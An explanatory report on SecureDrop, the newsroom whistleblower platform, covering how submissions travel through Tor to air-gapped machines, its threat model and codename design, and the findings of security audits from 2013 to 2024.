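# SecureDrop: how it works and what its security audits found

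## How SecureDrop works and whom it is meant to protect

SecureDrop is free software that news organisations run to receive documents and messages from sources who want to stay anonymous. It consists of two websites, one for sources and one for journalists, both on a server in the newsroom's own building. Dozens of organisations use it, including ProPublica and The New York Times. Freedom of the Press Foundation, a US non-profit, develops it and gives it away.

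SecureDrop responds to a change in how investigators find leakers. For decades, US prosecutors usually needed a reporter's testimony to convict a leaker, and reporters would go to jail rather than give it. Investigators can more easily get records of who contacted whom and when from phone companies and email providers, and the journalist may never find out. The current SecureDrop manual (2026) gives two examples. The US government subpoenaed records for twenty Associated Press phone lines without the AP's knowledge, and it obtained a warrant for the Gmail account of Fox News reporter James Rosen without telling him. Prosecutors pursued the alleged source in both cases, although the journalists had not identified anyone. With SecureDrop, source and journalist communicate only through a machine that the newsroom owns, rather than through a phone company or email provider, so a court order has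 to go to the newsroom, which can fight it.

Kevin Poulsen, an editor at Wired, had the idea for SecureDrop around 2011 and asked the programmer and activist Aaron Swartz to write the code. Swartz finished a first version, DeadDrop, in December 2012, a month before his death, according to the Tow Center's *A Brief History of the SecureDrop Project*. James Dolan, a computer-security specialist, reviewed and hardened the architecture around it. The New Yorker put the system online in May 2013 as StrongBox, and OpenNews' *The New Yorker Launches Strongbox* (2013) dates the launch to two days after the news about the Associated Press phone records. That October, Freedom of the Press Foundation (2013) announced that it had taken over the project and renamed it SecureDrop, and that it was hiring Dolan to maintain it.

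### The path of a submission

A source begins with Tor Browser, a modified version of Firefox that sends its traffic through the Tor network. Tor passes each connection through several volunteer-run relays, and no single relay has access to both the user's network address and the destination. The newsroom's SecureDrop site is an onion service, a site reachable only through Tor that hides its own network address as well as the visitor's. The source finds the site's ".onion" address on the newsroom's landing page, an ordinary web page, and can check it against Freedom of the Press Foundation's directory.

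Sources use a site called the Source Interface. If their browser still allows JavaScript (code that a web page runs on the visitor's computer), the site displays a banner with a request to turn it off, since an attacker could use such code against them. The site then displays a codename of seven random words, which the source has to remember. After that, the source can use a form to send a message, a file of up to 500 megabytes, or both.

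The upload travels encrypted through Tor to the Application Server, the machine in the newsroom that runs both websites. The connection's encryption ends there, so the server briefly holds the submission in readable form. It then encrypts the material with the public half of the newsroom's Submission Key and writes only the encrypted version to disk. Only the private half of the key can decrypt it, and that half is never on the server.

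To fetch the file, a journalist uses a laptop running Tails, an operating system that starts from a USB stick, sends its internet traffic through Tor and leaves no traces on the laptop's own disk. The Journalist Interface is also an onion service, but only browsers with an access token can reach it. The journalist then logs in with a passphrase and a six-digit code from a phone app or hardware key. The journalist can now download the submission but cannot read it on this laptop, which does not have the private key either.

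So the journalist copies the encrypted file to a USB stick and walks it over to the Secure Viewing Station. This is another laptop with Tails, stripped down, that never connects to any network. Security people call that separation an air gap. The private half of the Submission Key lives here and on offline backups. The journalist decrypts the file, reads it, removes identifying metadata if necessary, and prints it or copies what the newsroom intends to publish to an encrypted drive. (Newsrooms with the newer SecureDrop Workstation do all of this in isolated virtual machines on one laptop, and the 2026 manual treats that as the standard arrangement.)

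To reply, the journalist types a message into the Journalist Interface, and the server encrypts it for that source and stores it. The source gets no alert, because the newsroom has no address to write to, and has to return to the site and enter the codename to check for replies. According to the manual, sources should delete each reply after reading it, in case someone else later gets hold of the codename.

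### One secret in place of a name

A SecureDrop source logs in with only a seven-word codename, without a username or email address. Logging in with the same codename also lets the newsroom know that messages sent months apart come from the same person. Journalists never see the codename. Their list of sources shows a different, two-word name that the server generates for each source. Sources cannot choose either name, so they cannot pick one that gives them away.

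How hard the codename is to guess depends on how many words it has and on the size of the list they come from. Wordware, a catalogue of word lists, records 7,603 words for SecureDrop's. A random choice from 7,603 words is worth log2(7,603), or 12.892 bits, and the seven choices are independent:

7 × log2(7,603) ≈ 7 × 12.892 ≈ 90.2 bits

That is about 1.5 × 10^27 possible codenames. A machine that tried a trillion of them every second would need more than 40 million years to get through the list. (The University of Washington researchers who reviewed the software in 2013 made their own estimate for the codenames of that time.)

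In practice nobody could try codenames that fast, because the server stores only the output of running each one through scrypt, a function designed to take a lot of time and memory to compute. The server also mixes in a random value, called a salt, so that an attacker cannot prepare a table of outputs in advance. When the source returns, the server repeats the calculation and looks for a match. Someone who steals the stored values has to run scrypt for every guess.

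The codename also protects the replies a source receives. According to SecureDrop's *Threat Model*, the server keeps a separate encryption key for each source, with the codename as its passphrase. The server stores replies encrypted with that key. An intruder who copies the disk therefore cannot read the replies without also learning the codename, for instance by monitoring the server until the source next logs in.

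SecureDrop has no codename reset and could hardly offer one, because the newsroom knows nothing else about the source that would let it check a request. A source who forgets the codename loses any unread replies and must start again as a new source. The manual recommends memorising the codename and destroying any written copy, because anyone who finds a copy can write to the journalist as the source and read any remaining replies. They could not see earlier submissions, which the Source Interface does not display after login. A written copy would also show that the source had visited the site, though it would not prove that they submitted anything.

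### The machines in the newsroom

A second machine, the Monitor Server, runs OSSEC, a program that watches the Application Server for altered files and other signs of intrusion and sends encrypted email alerts to the newsroom's administrator. Both servers run Linux with patches against certain memory-corruption attacks, limits on what each program can access, and automatic nightly security updates.

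A dedicated firewall separates these machines from everything else, including the newsroom's own network. It is meant to stop an intruder in the office network from reaching SecureDrop, and to stop an attacker who sends a malicious document through SecureDrop from reaching the office network. The manual cites 2014 research which found that state-sponsored hackers had at some time targeted 21 of the top 25 news organisations.

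The servers' location matters as much for legal reasons as for technical ones. SecureDrop's overview of its air-gapped design requires the organisation to own the hardware and keep it on its premises, and rules out sharing one server among several newsrooms. If an outside company ran a shared server, a court could order that company to hand over data, and the newsrooms might never know. The recommended equipment costs $2,200 to $2,400. Staff time probably costs more, because someone who knows Linux has to install and maintain the system. The developers advise setting aside a week for installation and testing.

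The server stores little information about sources that a court could order a newsroom to hand over. It does not record a source's browser, operating system or network address, which Tor would have replaced anyway. For each source, it keeps only the date and time of the latest message, so an investigator could not use these timestamps to trace a pattern of contact over months. However, the Journalist Interface keeps access and error logs, and submissions stay on the server until somebody deletes them, which the developers urge journalists to do regularly.

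### What the threat model assumes

A threat model states what a system protects, against whom, and on what assumptions. The developers wrote SecureDrop's threat model for version 0.3, and it is still in the July 2026 manual. The adversaries it lists range from a lone individual using known vulnerabilities to a government that can record internet traffic on a large scale, exploit flaws nobody else knows about and plant hidden devices in hardware. The list also includes corporations and user error.

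SecureDrop's protection depends heavily on a long list of assumptions. The source must act sensibly, follow the instructions, have genuine copies of Tor Browser and Tails, and reach the real site. The source's computer and the newsroom's laptops, USB sticks, servers and firewall must be free of malware. Journalists and administrators must act in good faith. The organisation must want to protect its sources and resist any demand to identify them or hand over their submissions, encrypted or not. Tor and its onion services, Tails, Linux and the encryption must all work as designed.

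The developers' threat model includes a government with hardware implants and secret exploits, but they also assume that the computers are clean. The two are somewhat in tension because, read strictly, the assumption would exclude the attacks such a government would be likely to try. However, most of the document covers the machines one at a time and describes what an attacker gets when an assumption fails.

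| Target | Attacker controls it while it is running | Somebody seizes it switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Application Server | Codenames, new submissions and messages in readable form as they pass through; the private keys behind the onion addresses | Any unencrypted files, including logs and scrypt values; stored submissions stay locked |
| Monitor Server | Alerts and email credentials; the power to suppress warnings; possibly a route into the Application Server | Alerts and logs |
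| Journalist's laptop, with Tails stick, passphrases and two-factor device | Encrypted submissions; the ability to delete them and to write to sources as the newsroom | Decrypted documents that the journalist has stored there; the Tails stick needs its own passphrase |
| Secure Viewing Station | The private half of the Submission Key and any decrypted submissions on the machine | Nothing, if the disk encryption holds |

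An intruder can do the most harm to active sources by taking control of the Application Server. The server, not the source's computer, encrypts submissions, so anyone in full control of it can read each one as it arrives. Readable submissions may also remain in its memory for up to 24 hours. Even with full control, an intruder cannot decrypt older stored submissions without the private key, which is kept on the other side of the air gap.

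SecureDrop's site asks visitors to turn JavaScript off, so it cannot encrypt a file inside their browser, and the server must do it instead. *The SecureDrop Protocol* (Berra, Linker and colleagues, 2026) describes the lack of end-to-end encryption as a serious risk if newsrooms moved their servers to a cloud company, and proposes a protocol that encrypts messages on the sender's device.

Seizing a server that is powered off exposes less than a live break-in. If police take a running server, they can also examine its memory. The disk reveals more than it would with full-disk encryption, and the audit *Pentest Report* (Aranguren, Ortiz and colleagues, 2024) listed the lack of it among the points to harden. Submissions are encrypted separately, so a seized disk mostly reveals configuration, logs and the site's keys. Anyone with those keys could set up a false site at the newsroom's real onion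 address.

An attacker with a journalist's laptop and credentials still cannot read submissions, but can message sources while posing as the journalist. Sources have good reason to believe that a message sent through SecureDrop comes from the journalist they trust, so the attacker could ask them who they are. Losing an administrator's credentials is worse, because they give an attacker access to both servers and to everything in the table's first row.

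The Secure Viewing Station holds the private key, the system's most valuable secret. It is the hardest machine to reach because it is not connected to any network, but it opens files that anyone on the internet can submit. A malicious document that exploits a flaw in the viewing software would run its code on the same machine as the key and, quite possibly, other sources' documents. The malware would then need a way to get data across the air gap. The developers mention two: the USB sticks that journalists carry back and forth, and a QR code that a journalist might scan with a phone. Updates also have to arrive by USB stick, and newsrooms may be slow to install them, so the station can end up running older software than the other machines.

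### What the design cannot prevent

Tor hides what a source is doing, but an employer or internet provider can still see that the source is using Tor, and can block it. For this reason, the manual tells sources to stay off their home and work networks and use their own computer at a café they do not normally visit. For the most sensitive disclosures, it suggests buying a new computer with cash. An adversary that watches traffic across the whole internet may be able to link a source to a particular newsroom's server. In a leak investigation, such an adversary may only need to compare the people who had access to a document with those who had read about SecureDrop and those who had used Tor, because the overlap might be one person.

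The landing page is also vulnerable because it is on the ordinary web, where a powerful attacker could forge its security certificate and show the visitor a false onion address. The source would then upload everything to the attacker, even though the Tor connection was working properly.

SecureDrop cannot protect a source whose computer is compromised. Malware can copy the documents and record the codename as the source types it, and the newsroom would notice nothing unusual. Monitoring software on an employer's laptop can do the same. SecureDrop, like any software, also cannot help a source who tells a colleague about the leak.

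According to SecureDrop's list of attacks and countermeasures, no technical or operational measure in the system can mitigate legal threats against a source, a journalist or a news organisation. Keeping the server in the newsroom ensures that the newsroom hears about a court order and can contest it, but it may still lose, or the publisher may decide not to fight.

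## What the University of Washington review found in 2013

The first major audit of this design dates from August 2013, when the software was still called DeadDrop and The New Yorker was running it as StrongBox. In *DeadDrop/StrongBox Security Assessment*, Czeskis, Mah and colleagues (2013) examined the design, code and documentation as of 4 June, tried to install the system, and looked at StrongBox from outside. Six of the eight authors were at the University of Washington, including the computer scientist Tadayoshi Kohno. The other two were Jacob Appelbaum, a Tor developer, and Bruce Schneier, a security expert.

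The authors say that they worked free of charge, had no stake in the outcome, and were independent of the developers and of anyone using the software. Kevin Poulsen did read a draft. The Tow Center writes in its history that the Freedom of the Press Foundation adopted the project and then hired the team to audit it. The dates do not fit that account, because the assessment is dated 11 August and the Foundation officially began managing the project in September, as its director Trevor Timm wrote in OpenNews' *SecureDrop, the Open-Source Submission Platform for Journalists and Whistleblowers*. When the Foundation announced the takeover in October, it described the audit as already complete and did not claim to have commissioned it.

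The team found the core of DeadDrop technically decent. They searched the code for common web application flaws, such as input that an attacker can turn into commands, memory overflows and misused encryption, and found none. They assumed that Tor and GPG, the encryption program DeadDrop relied on, were secure. But they did not think the system was ready for a world with "nation-state capable adversaries and non-expert users". Their main reasons were faulty installation instructions, missing version numbers, the journalists' connection to the server, identifying data left in documents, and the lack of advice to sources on staying anonymous.

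Schneier (2013), in *SecureDrop*, called the problems "largely procedural", and the Freedom of the Press Foundation (2013) stressed that the audit had found no critical flaws in the code. These descriptions are fair to most of the problems but slightly generous, since a few, including the way DeadDrop stored codenames, were in the software itself.

### The trial installation

The team followed the installation guide as a newsroom's administrator would, and after about 30 person-hours they still did not have a complete system. The main document was 436 lines long. Some of its commands contained misspelled names, and some steps involved downloading software onto machines that, according to the guide, must never go online. The scripts for setting up and hardening the servers had worse problems. The developers had disabled important parts of them, and when the team re-enabled those parts, they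 failed or depended on other unfinished parts.

The team eventually got DeadDrop working, although the Tow Center writes that they gave up. Their installation lacked the monitoring server, the journalists' secure connection and some of the hardening. This is arguably worse than an outright failure, because sources could have used the site without noticing that the layers meant to contain an intruder were missing. Czeskis and colleagues thought an ordinary administrator might well end up with much the same installation.

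The Foundation rewrote the instructions before its October relaunch, and within weeks it had reworked the installation and merged the two web servers into one, according to OpenNews. But installation stayed largely manual and error-prone until version 0.3 automated it in 2015, according to the Foundation's own announcement, *Announcing the new version of SecureDrop*.

The researchers tested their own running copy as both journalists and sources. As journalists, they had to decrypt files with typed commands, and the decrypted files had no name or extension, so they had to work out what kind of file each one was. As sources, they got no reliable sign that an upload had finished, and they accidentally cut off large files by closing the browser too early. A real source might lose a document this way after taking great risks to obtain it.

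The researchers also tested what a hostile organisation could do by flooding the system with data. A 17-line script filled the journalists' inbox with junk that the software gave them no way to delete, and the researchers themselves missed important submissions in the clutter. A journalist has to take each junk file to the Secure Viewing Station, because nobody can tell what an encrypted file contains without decrypting it. Very large uploads filled the server's disk, and later uploads then failed without any warning to the source or journalist. A specially made one-megabyte archive expanded to a terabyte on the viewing station.

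The Foundation made deletion easier that autumn. Flooding is harder to stop, because Tor hides where the traffic comes from, so the server can't just block one sender. Myers (2025), a SecureDrop developer, points out in the talk *Designing the next generation of SecureDrop* that Tor's slowness helps a little, because an attacker takes longer to fill the disk.

### Five uploads and what they gave away

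The researchers tested what a source might reveal by accident. As a stand-in for an anti-government manifesto, they uploaded the US Declaration of Independence in five forms, without cleaning the files first. They then looked at what a journalist could learn from the metadata, the information that cameras and programs store in a file alongside its visible content.

| Upload | Author's name | Operating system | GPS location | Phone type | Date and time |
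|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphone photo of a screen | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The photo, exported as a PDF | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| The photo, pasted into a Word document | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Web page, saved as a PDF | Yes | Yes | No | Not applicable | Yes |
| Screenshot of the web page | No | Yes | No | Not applicable | No |

All five files revealed something, and the Word document revealed everything on the list. It kept the photo's GPS coordinates and added the author's name. A test of five files made with 2013 software cannot measure how often real sources reveal their identities, but it does show that a document can contain the coordinates of a source's home even when Tor fully hides their network address.

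Metadata can also expose someone whose name is not in it. In the team's example, Bob writes a document and gives one version of it to Alice and Charlie only. If that version leaks with Bob's details still in the metadata, anyone who questions Bob can narrow the suspects to Alice and Charlie.

Czeskis and colleagues recommended showing sources the metadata and asking whether to remove it, ideally before the file left their computer. They did not want the software to strip everything automatically, because metadata can be evidence that a document is genuine. The Freedom of the Press Foundation agreed, and in October 2013 it listed a metadata filter among the features it hoped to add. The journalist now removes metadata after decrypting the file. This protects the source from readers of the published document, but not from the newsroom or anyone who obtains its decrypted copies.

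### The look at StrongBox

To avoid harming a live system, the researchers examined only what any visitor could see and made some test submissions. The New Yorker's page about StrongBox used an unencrypted connection, so an attacker on the network could have replaced the onion address with a false one. The researchers could also reach StrongBox in an ordinary browser through public gateways that relay traffic to onion services. A source who did that would lose Tor's protection, so the researchers wanted DeadDrop to refuse such connections.

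StrongBox's server also revealed which version of its web software it was running. The setup scripts would have switched that off, so the team inferred that The New Yorker had not fully run them either. A single line in a server's reply is weak evidence. If the inference is right, the scripts were not fully run even though James Dolan, who installed StrongBox, had helped design the security architecture.

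The test submissions asked for a reply. A media contact also told the StrongBox staff about them repeatedly and asked them to look. After more than nine weeks, nobody had answered. The researchers had built the documents to contact their own servers if someone opened them on an online computer, as a check on whether the staff really used the air gap. Without a reply, they could not tell whether the staff had received the files at all, let alone how they handled them. (The New Yorker later responded to the assessment, according to the Freedom of the Press Foundation.)

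The result comes from one magazine in its first months with the software, so it is weak evidence about other newsrooms. But slow replies are a security problem, because a source waiting for an answer has to keep logging in, and Czeskis and colleagues considered every visit an added risk.

### Could an attacker guess a codename?

DeadDrop gave each source four words from a list of about 129,000. A random choice from that many words is worth log2(129,000), or about 17 bits, so a whole codename was worth:

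4 × 17 = 68 bits

That is 2^68, or about 3 × 10^20, possible codenames. The team thought this was far too few if an attacker had copied the server's disk. The server stored only a hash of each codename (the output of a one-way function), as it does now, so an attacker would have to hash guesses until one matched. But DeadDrop used a fast hash function, so each guess took little computation. A match would let the attacker read the journalist's replies to that source, but not the documents the source had submitted.

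Czeskis and colleagues estimated that $2.5 million of off-the-shelf machines could try every codename in 10 weeks. They did not show their working, but it is easy to reconstruct. Ten weeks is 6,048,000 seconds:

2^68 ÷ 6,048,000 ≈ 4.9 × 10^13 guesses a second

So the attacker would need to make 49 trillion guesses a second. The team linked to a Butterfly Labs Bitcoin miner that computed 50 billion hashes a second. About 1,000 of these miners would reach the required speed, and the budget would allow about $2,500 for each. The estimate evidently counts every Bitcoin hash as one guess at a codename.

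Bitcoin miners cannot make such guesses because their chips cannot take a codename as input. The chips take the header of a block of transactions, vary a few numbers in it, apply the SHA-256 hash function twice, and report only results below a target. Solar Designer (2018) ruled out reusing miners to crack passwords for these reasons, on a mailing list for users of a password-cracking program.

The blog rya.nc calculated that even if the chips did accept any input, passing each guess and its result through the miner's USB connection would limit it to 1.5 million guesses a second. A thousand miners would need more than 6,000 years to try every codename. Graphics cards can make these guesses, and rya.nc put a high-end card of the time at about 1 billion a second. To finish in 10 weeks, an attacker would have needed about 49,000 cards, and $2.5 million would have allowed $51 per card.

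The mining machines weren't readily available, either. The US Federal Trade Commission's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2014) alleged that in September 2013, Butterfly Labs still owed machines to more than 20,000 customers who had paid in full.

A reader pointed out in LWN's *Comments on "DeadDrop and Strongbox"* (2013), a discussion on a Linux news site, that DeadDrop mixed a secret value from the server into each hash. Someone who stole only the hashes could not have tested guesses against them, but someone who copied the whole disk would presumably have had the secret too.

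The team's price was therefore much too low, but their advice to use a slower hash was still right. A government could commission chips for this calculation. It could also check each guess against every source on the server at once, because the secret was the same for all of them. A slow hash adds almost no work for a newsroom's server, which only has to compute it when a source logs in.

A more immediate drawback of the long word list was that it was full of words hardly anyone knows. One codename was "baguios dipnoans sadhu stink", and the researchers could not remember theirs even with several people trying. Sources would have to write their codenames down, and an investigator might find the note. The list also included 219 words with characters outside the basic English set, so about 0.7% of codenames contained a word that was hard to type on an American keyboard.

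By October 2013, the Freedom of the Press Foundation had increased the number of words in each codename and was drawing them from Diceware, a shorter word list made for passphrases. It had also adopted bcrypt, a deliberately slow hash function. The current seven-word scheme allows millions of times as many codenames as the one the team reviewed.

The team also saw in the code that DeadDrop could give two sources the same codename, which would let the second read the first one's replies. Even with a million sources, the odds that any two shared a codename by chance would have been about one in 600 million. The developers fixed the flaw in version 0.3, after a later audit raised it again.

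### Criticisms of the design

Czeskis and colleagues considered most of the design reasonable for its purpose. Their most far-reaching objection was that the server encrypted submissions. They wanted the source's computer to encrypt them instead, perhaps with an add-on for Tor Browser or a program included in Tails.

The Freedom of the Press Foundation liked the idea but saw many open questions. SecureDrop still encrypts on the server because sources browse without JavaScript. The developers plan to address this with the SecureDrop Protocol.

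The team worried that journalists would not put up with the air gap. Someone on deadline might decrypt the files on an office desktop rather than carry them between computers on USB sticks, leaving the documents on a networked computer that a malicious file could attack. The team suggested that journalists could instead restart their desktop in Tails to read sensitive files, which is less work but gives up the separate offline machine. The developers kept the air gap, and Myers still called the system "clunky" in 2025. Newsrooms can now avoid carrying files between computers by using the SecureDrop Workstation, which left its pilot stage in 2024, according to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *SecureDrop looking back at 2025* (2025).

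In 2013, journalists reached the server through a VPN, an encrypted tunnel between two points on the internet. A VPN hides the contents of the traffic but not the location of either end. If a newsroom kept its servers off-site, someone watching the connection could learn which building to raid. Czeskis and colleagues recommended an onion service instead, but acknowledged that unusual Tor traffic might still draw attention to the servers. The Foundation switched to an onion service before the October relaunch.

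DeadDrop also had no version numbers. Many updates only corrected typos, so a newsroom could mistake a critical security update for one of these. It could also install code that nobody had properly tested. Without distinct releases, outside experts had no particular version to vouch for. The Foundation introduced version numbers, starting at 0.1, and displayed them on every page. From version 0.3 it also signed its releases so that administrators could check that the code was genuine.

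None of this helps a source who wants to know what is running on the newsroom's server, because a tampered server can display any version number. The team imagined a government that seizes a DeadDrop server, forbids the newsroom to speak about it, and keeps the site running to catch the source. They knew of no such order but saw no reason one would be impossible. They suggested that The New Yorker publish its version of the code and print a fingerprint of it in the magazine. Readers could then check the published code, but not whether the server was running it. Sources still have to trust the newsroom about what the server runs. The SecureDrop Protocol would reduce the damage from a tampered server by hiding more from the server.

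### What a test of the code would have missed

The security firm Cure53 later tested SecureDrop with access to the servers. In *Pentest Report SecureDrop*, the testers deliberately left out the documentation, the installation process and the management of the code, where Czeskis and colleagues had found many of the problems. A code test can show whether an attacker can break into a properly installed server, but not whether newsrooms will install the server properly, whether sources will remember their codenames, or whether anyone will read what they send.

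The 2013 trials were small, and they were carried out by security researchers rather than reporters or newsroom administrators, which probably made the system look easier to use than it was. The Freedom of the Press Foundation's later experience also suggests this. Before version 0.3, it strongly recommended that newsrooms build a hardened version of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and gave them simple instructions. It reported that few did, because maintaining the kernel was too much trouble. From version 0.3, the installer put the hardened kernel on every server automatically.

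## Penetration tests and code audits of the server

After the University of Washington review, security firms took over auditing SecureDrop. Their main method is the penetration test, in which testers try to break into a system with the owner's permission. In a white-box test, they can read the source code and log in to the servers, while in a black-box test they start with only what an outside attacker would have. Cure53, iSEC Partners (twice) and 7ASecurity tested the SecureDrop server between 2013 and 2024, and none reported a critical flaw.

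### Cure53, December 2013

Three people from Cure53, a German firm, tested SecureDrop from 2 to 6 December 2013. *Pentest-Report SecureDrop 12.2013* (Heiderich, K. and Fäßler, 2013) describes both white-box and black-box tests, with console access to the two servers. The team focused on the web application and left out everything the Washington researchers had already reported.

The testers counted eleven weaknesses, and the Freedom of the Press Foundation repeated that figure. However, the index of the testers' report lists twelve, and the body describes thirteen, two of which share a number. Seven of the thirteen are medium severity and six are low severity. Several were small omissions, such as error pages that lacked the browser security settings SecureDrop sent with its other pages.

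One low-rated finding was that SecureDrop stored the source's codename unencrypted in a cookie, a piece of data that the browser sends back with each request to keep the source logged in. SecureDrop signed the cookie so that the server could detect changes to it, but anyone who obtained the cookie could still read the codename and log in as the source. The rating was presumably low because the cookie was hard to get, since it stayed in the source's browser and travelled only through Tor. The testers advised encrypting the cookie's contents or keeping them on the server.

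Cure53 found that the servers' own firewall rules did not restrict outgoing traffic, and rated the problem medium. An intruder who managed to run code on a server could have connected to any machine on the internet and used the connection to control the server or send data out. Cure53 recommended allowing outgoing connections only from the accounts that needed them, which would limit what an intruder could do after breaking in.

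The third problem was in SecureDrop's help pages, which linked to outside websites. When a visitor follows a link, the browser normally sends the new site the address of the previous page, so those sites could have recorded that someone had just visited a particular newsroom's SecureDrop. Tor would still have hidden the visitor's network address. But the links were on pages with safety advice, including the one about turning JavaScript off, so the most careful sources may have been the most likely to click them. Cure53 rated the problem as medium severity and suggested showing the web addresses as plain text for sources to copy.

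The testers disagreed with the advice to turn JavaScript off. They thought SecureDrop could instead instruct the browser to refuse outside code and block leaks to other sites, but the developers kept the advice.

Cure53 and the developers also discussed attacks that were too theoretical or elaborate to test. Encryption hides the contents of traffic but not its size. SecureDrop's static pages always had the same size, so someone watching a connection might recognise a visit from the amount of data. An observer who knew the exact size of a leaked document could look for an upload to match. Random padding would obscure both sizes, but the testers' suggestion for padding uploads involved JavaScript.

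Cure53 also considered a journalist who turns against a source or takes a bribe. Such a journalist could send the source an encryption key with malware hidden in the file, or talk the source into giving a name. Cure53 wanted SecureDrop to warn sources not to follow a journalist's instructions blindly. The testers also found that a journalist could lock a source out by sending a message with certain characters, which crashed the page whenever the source logged in.

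The testers concluded that SecureDrop was "very well-hardened" and that its greatest challenge was to get less technical people to use it without revealing who they were. The second point was their judgement, since they had not tested it on users, but it agrees with what the Washington team experienced. The developers fixed several weaknesses during the test week, and the Freedom of the Press Foundation said that version 0.2.1 fixed the rest.

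### iSEC Partners, June 2014

iSEC Partners, now part of NCC Group, carried out the next audit over several weeks in June 2014. This time the Freedom of the Press Foundation asked for a review of the full stack, including the web application, operating system, firewall rules and intrusion monitoring. iSEC found no critical weaknesses but rated two as high severity, one of them in a third-party component.

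The Foundation described ten issues in its announcement but didn't say which two were high severity. They are probably the first two listed. The issues' reference numbers are out of sequence, which suggests that the list is ordered by severity, and iSEC put the most severe findings first in its report the following year.

The first issue on the list is that the servers did not install security patches correctly because the automatic updater was misconfigured. Such a server can keep running software with publicly known flaws while its administrator believes it is up to date. The second is a way to bypass the two-factor check on the journalists' site. The check depended on an add-on module for the web server, apparently a third-party component. The developers replaced the updater and wrote their own login system, which requires a password as well as a code.

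According to the Foundation, iSEC considered all the weaknesses difficult to exploit, and most of them useful only in combination with another, unknown flaw. Leon (2015) notes in *iSEC reviews SecureDrop* that the two earlier audits had already covered most of the easy findings.

The hardest issue to fix was that readable submissions stayed in the server's memory. iSEC showed that parts of a source's message could remain there for hours. The developers spent more than a month on this. They first changed the application to overwrite its memory, which left fewer copies but did not remove them all. They then ended the application's process after every request, and found that the web server was keeping copies too. Restarting the web server cleared those copies but also cut off any upload in progress, and large uploads through Tor can take a long time. They finally set the servers to reboot every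 24 hours, so a submission can remain in memory for up to a day.

iSEC finished by mid-July 2014, but the Foundation published the results only in March 2015, together with version 0.3. Fixing the issues took time, and the developers were also rebuilding the installation process. They had wanted to write as little new code as possible after the audit, because no outsider would have reviewed it. They ended up with a new login system and a new installer, so the version that newsrooms received was quite different from the one iSEC had tested.

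### iSEC Partners again, May and June 2015

On 1 April 2015, someone disclosed a vulnerability in SecureDrop on a public mailing list without warning the developers. It was the first such report. The Freedom of the Press Foundation says it sent out a fix within 24 hours and that other layers of protection had kept the bug from affecting any newsroom. It then hired iSEC again to look for similar problems in everything that had changed since the last audit.

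Two consultants spent four person-weeks on version 0.3.3 between 24 May and 5 June, and a third helped without pay for a week. The Open Technology Fund, a US organisation that supports internet-freedom software, paid for the work. Salas and Leon (2015), in *SecureDrop Configuration Review & Application Penetration Test*, list ten findings: one medium, two low and seven "informational", iSEC's term for points that pose no immediate risk. They rated all ten as highly difficult to exploit.

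The medium-severity finding was that the servers downloaded system updates over unencrypted connections. The updates were digitally signed, so an attacker could not simply alter them. But someone watching the network could recognise a SecureDrop server by the set of packages it requested, and could block a security update without the server raising an alarm.

Three findings concerned the new login system. An attacker could find out which journalist usernames existed, because the site slowed down repeated guesses only for real usernames. A very long password could overload the server. The developers had also left in a line of test code that printed journalists' passwords, although apparently nothing saved the output. An attacker would first have needed an access token to reach the login page, but an audit of the finished version 0.3 could have caught mistakes like these.

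The Foundation announced that version 0.3.4 implemented all of iSEC's short-term solutions. For the medium-severity finding and both low-severity ones, the short-term solution was to accept the risk. The release therefore fixed mostly informational points, and the Foundation put off the more thorough changes.

iSEC also reviewed the hardened Linux kernel that version 0.3 had made standard. It uses Grsecurity, a set of patches against memory-corruption attacks, in which an attacker sends a program input that overwrites part of its memory and makes it run the attacker's instructions. The application may still contain such a bug, but the patches make it much harder to use. Salas and Leon thought this significantly raised the bar for an attacker.

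The Secure Viewing Station had no such kernel, because Tails did not include one. The consultants expected that as the server got harder to attack, attackers would turn to the viewing station, which has to open whatever a stranger sends. They suggested moving files on optical discs, since a USB stick can contain a disguised keyboard or Wi-Fi card. The Foundation agreed and made securing the journalists' side its main goal for the rest of 2015.

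The consultants excluded attacks on hardware and on the Tor network, in line with SecureDrop's threat model, which assumes that both are sound. This was a sensible use of four person-weeks, since a separate team develops Tor, but iSEC's good results don't show how well SecureDrop would withstand such attacks.

The report that the Foundation published in July omitted one finding, which concerned OSSEC, the program that the Monitor Server uses to watch the Application Server. iSEC wanted to give OSSEC's maintainers time to fix the problem. OSSEC encrypted the messages between the two machines but began every encryption from the same starting value. Messages that began with the same words therefore also began the same way when encrypted, which could help an eavesdropper work out their contents. OSSEC also could not reliably detect changes made to a message in transit.

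Nearly six months after iSEC reported the problem, the maintainers had not fixed it, but they agreed to publication. The Freedom of the Press Foundation released the full report in December 2015. The foundation called the flaws serious but did not think they endangered SecureDrop, because the messages travel only between the two servers, behind their own firewall. iSEC had not tried to build a working attack.

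### 7ASecurity, May and June 2024

7ASecurity's audit was much larger, with seven auditors and 52 working days. The firm tested a release candidate of version 2.9.0, including a recent change of encryption software, on a setup like a newsroom's. The Open Technology Fund paid again. Aranguren and colleagues found three vulnerabilities:

- **Medium:** an administrator could open the setup code for another user's two-factor login, and so generate that person's login codes.
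- **Low:** a hostile web page could log a source or journalist out, over and over.
- **Low:** any program on the Application Server could read and change the contents of Redis, a small database there, without a password.

The Freedom of the Press Foundation fixed all three issues in version 2.10.0, and 7ASecurity confirmed the fixes. Only someone who was already an administrator could exploit the medium-severity issue, which limits the added risk.

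The auditors also made 15 recommendations for hardening the system, six of which they rated medium. 7ASecurity reports fixes for two, which added stricter checks on journalists' passwords and partial protection against floods of traffic. Some of the others involve trade-offs. For example, the auditors wanted the servers to keep more detailed logs and copy them to another machine, since an intruder might otherwise go unnoticed, but SecureDrop deliberately keeps few logs so that there is little for a court or a thief to take.

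The audit also examined the supply chain, the route code takes from the developers to a newsroom's server. 7ASecurity rated it Level 1 out of a maximum of 3 under SLSA, a framework from Google. The developers reviewed each other's changes and published build records, but they built the software on their own laptops rather than on a controlled service that signs a record of each build. Malware on one of those laptops could perhaps alter a package before release, and automatic updates would then deliver it to newsrooms. The auditors found no significant vulnerabilities in the server that distributes the packages.

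7ASecurity also reviewed the threat model and questioned its assumption that journalists act in good faith. Cure53 had raised the risk of a rogue journalist more than ten years earlier. Sources cannot see which journalist wrote a reply, so someone with a stolen account can impersonate a journalist the source trusts. The auditors suggested giving journalists pseudonyms that sources can see and limiting each journalist to certain conversations.

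### The pledge and the record

In October 2013, the Freedom of the Press Foundation said it planned to commission regular audits. When it published Cure53's results in 2014, it promised that a different team would audit every major version before newsrooms used it, and that it would publish the findings.

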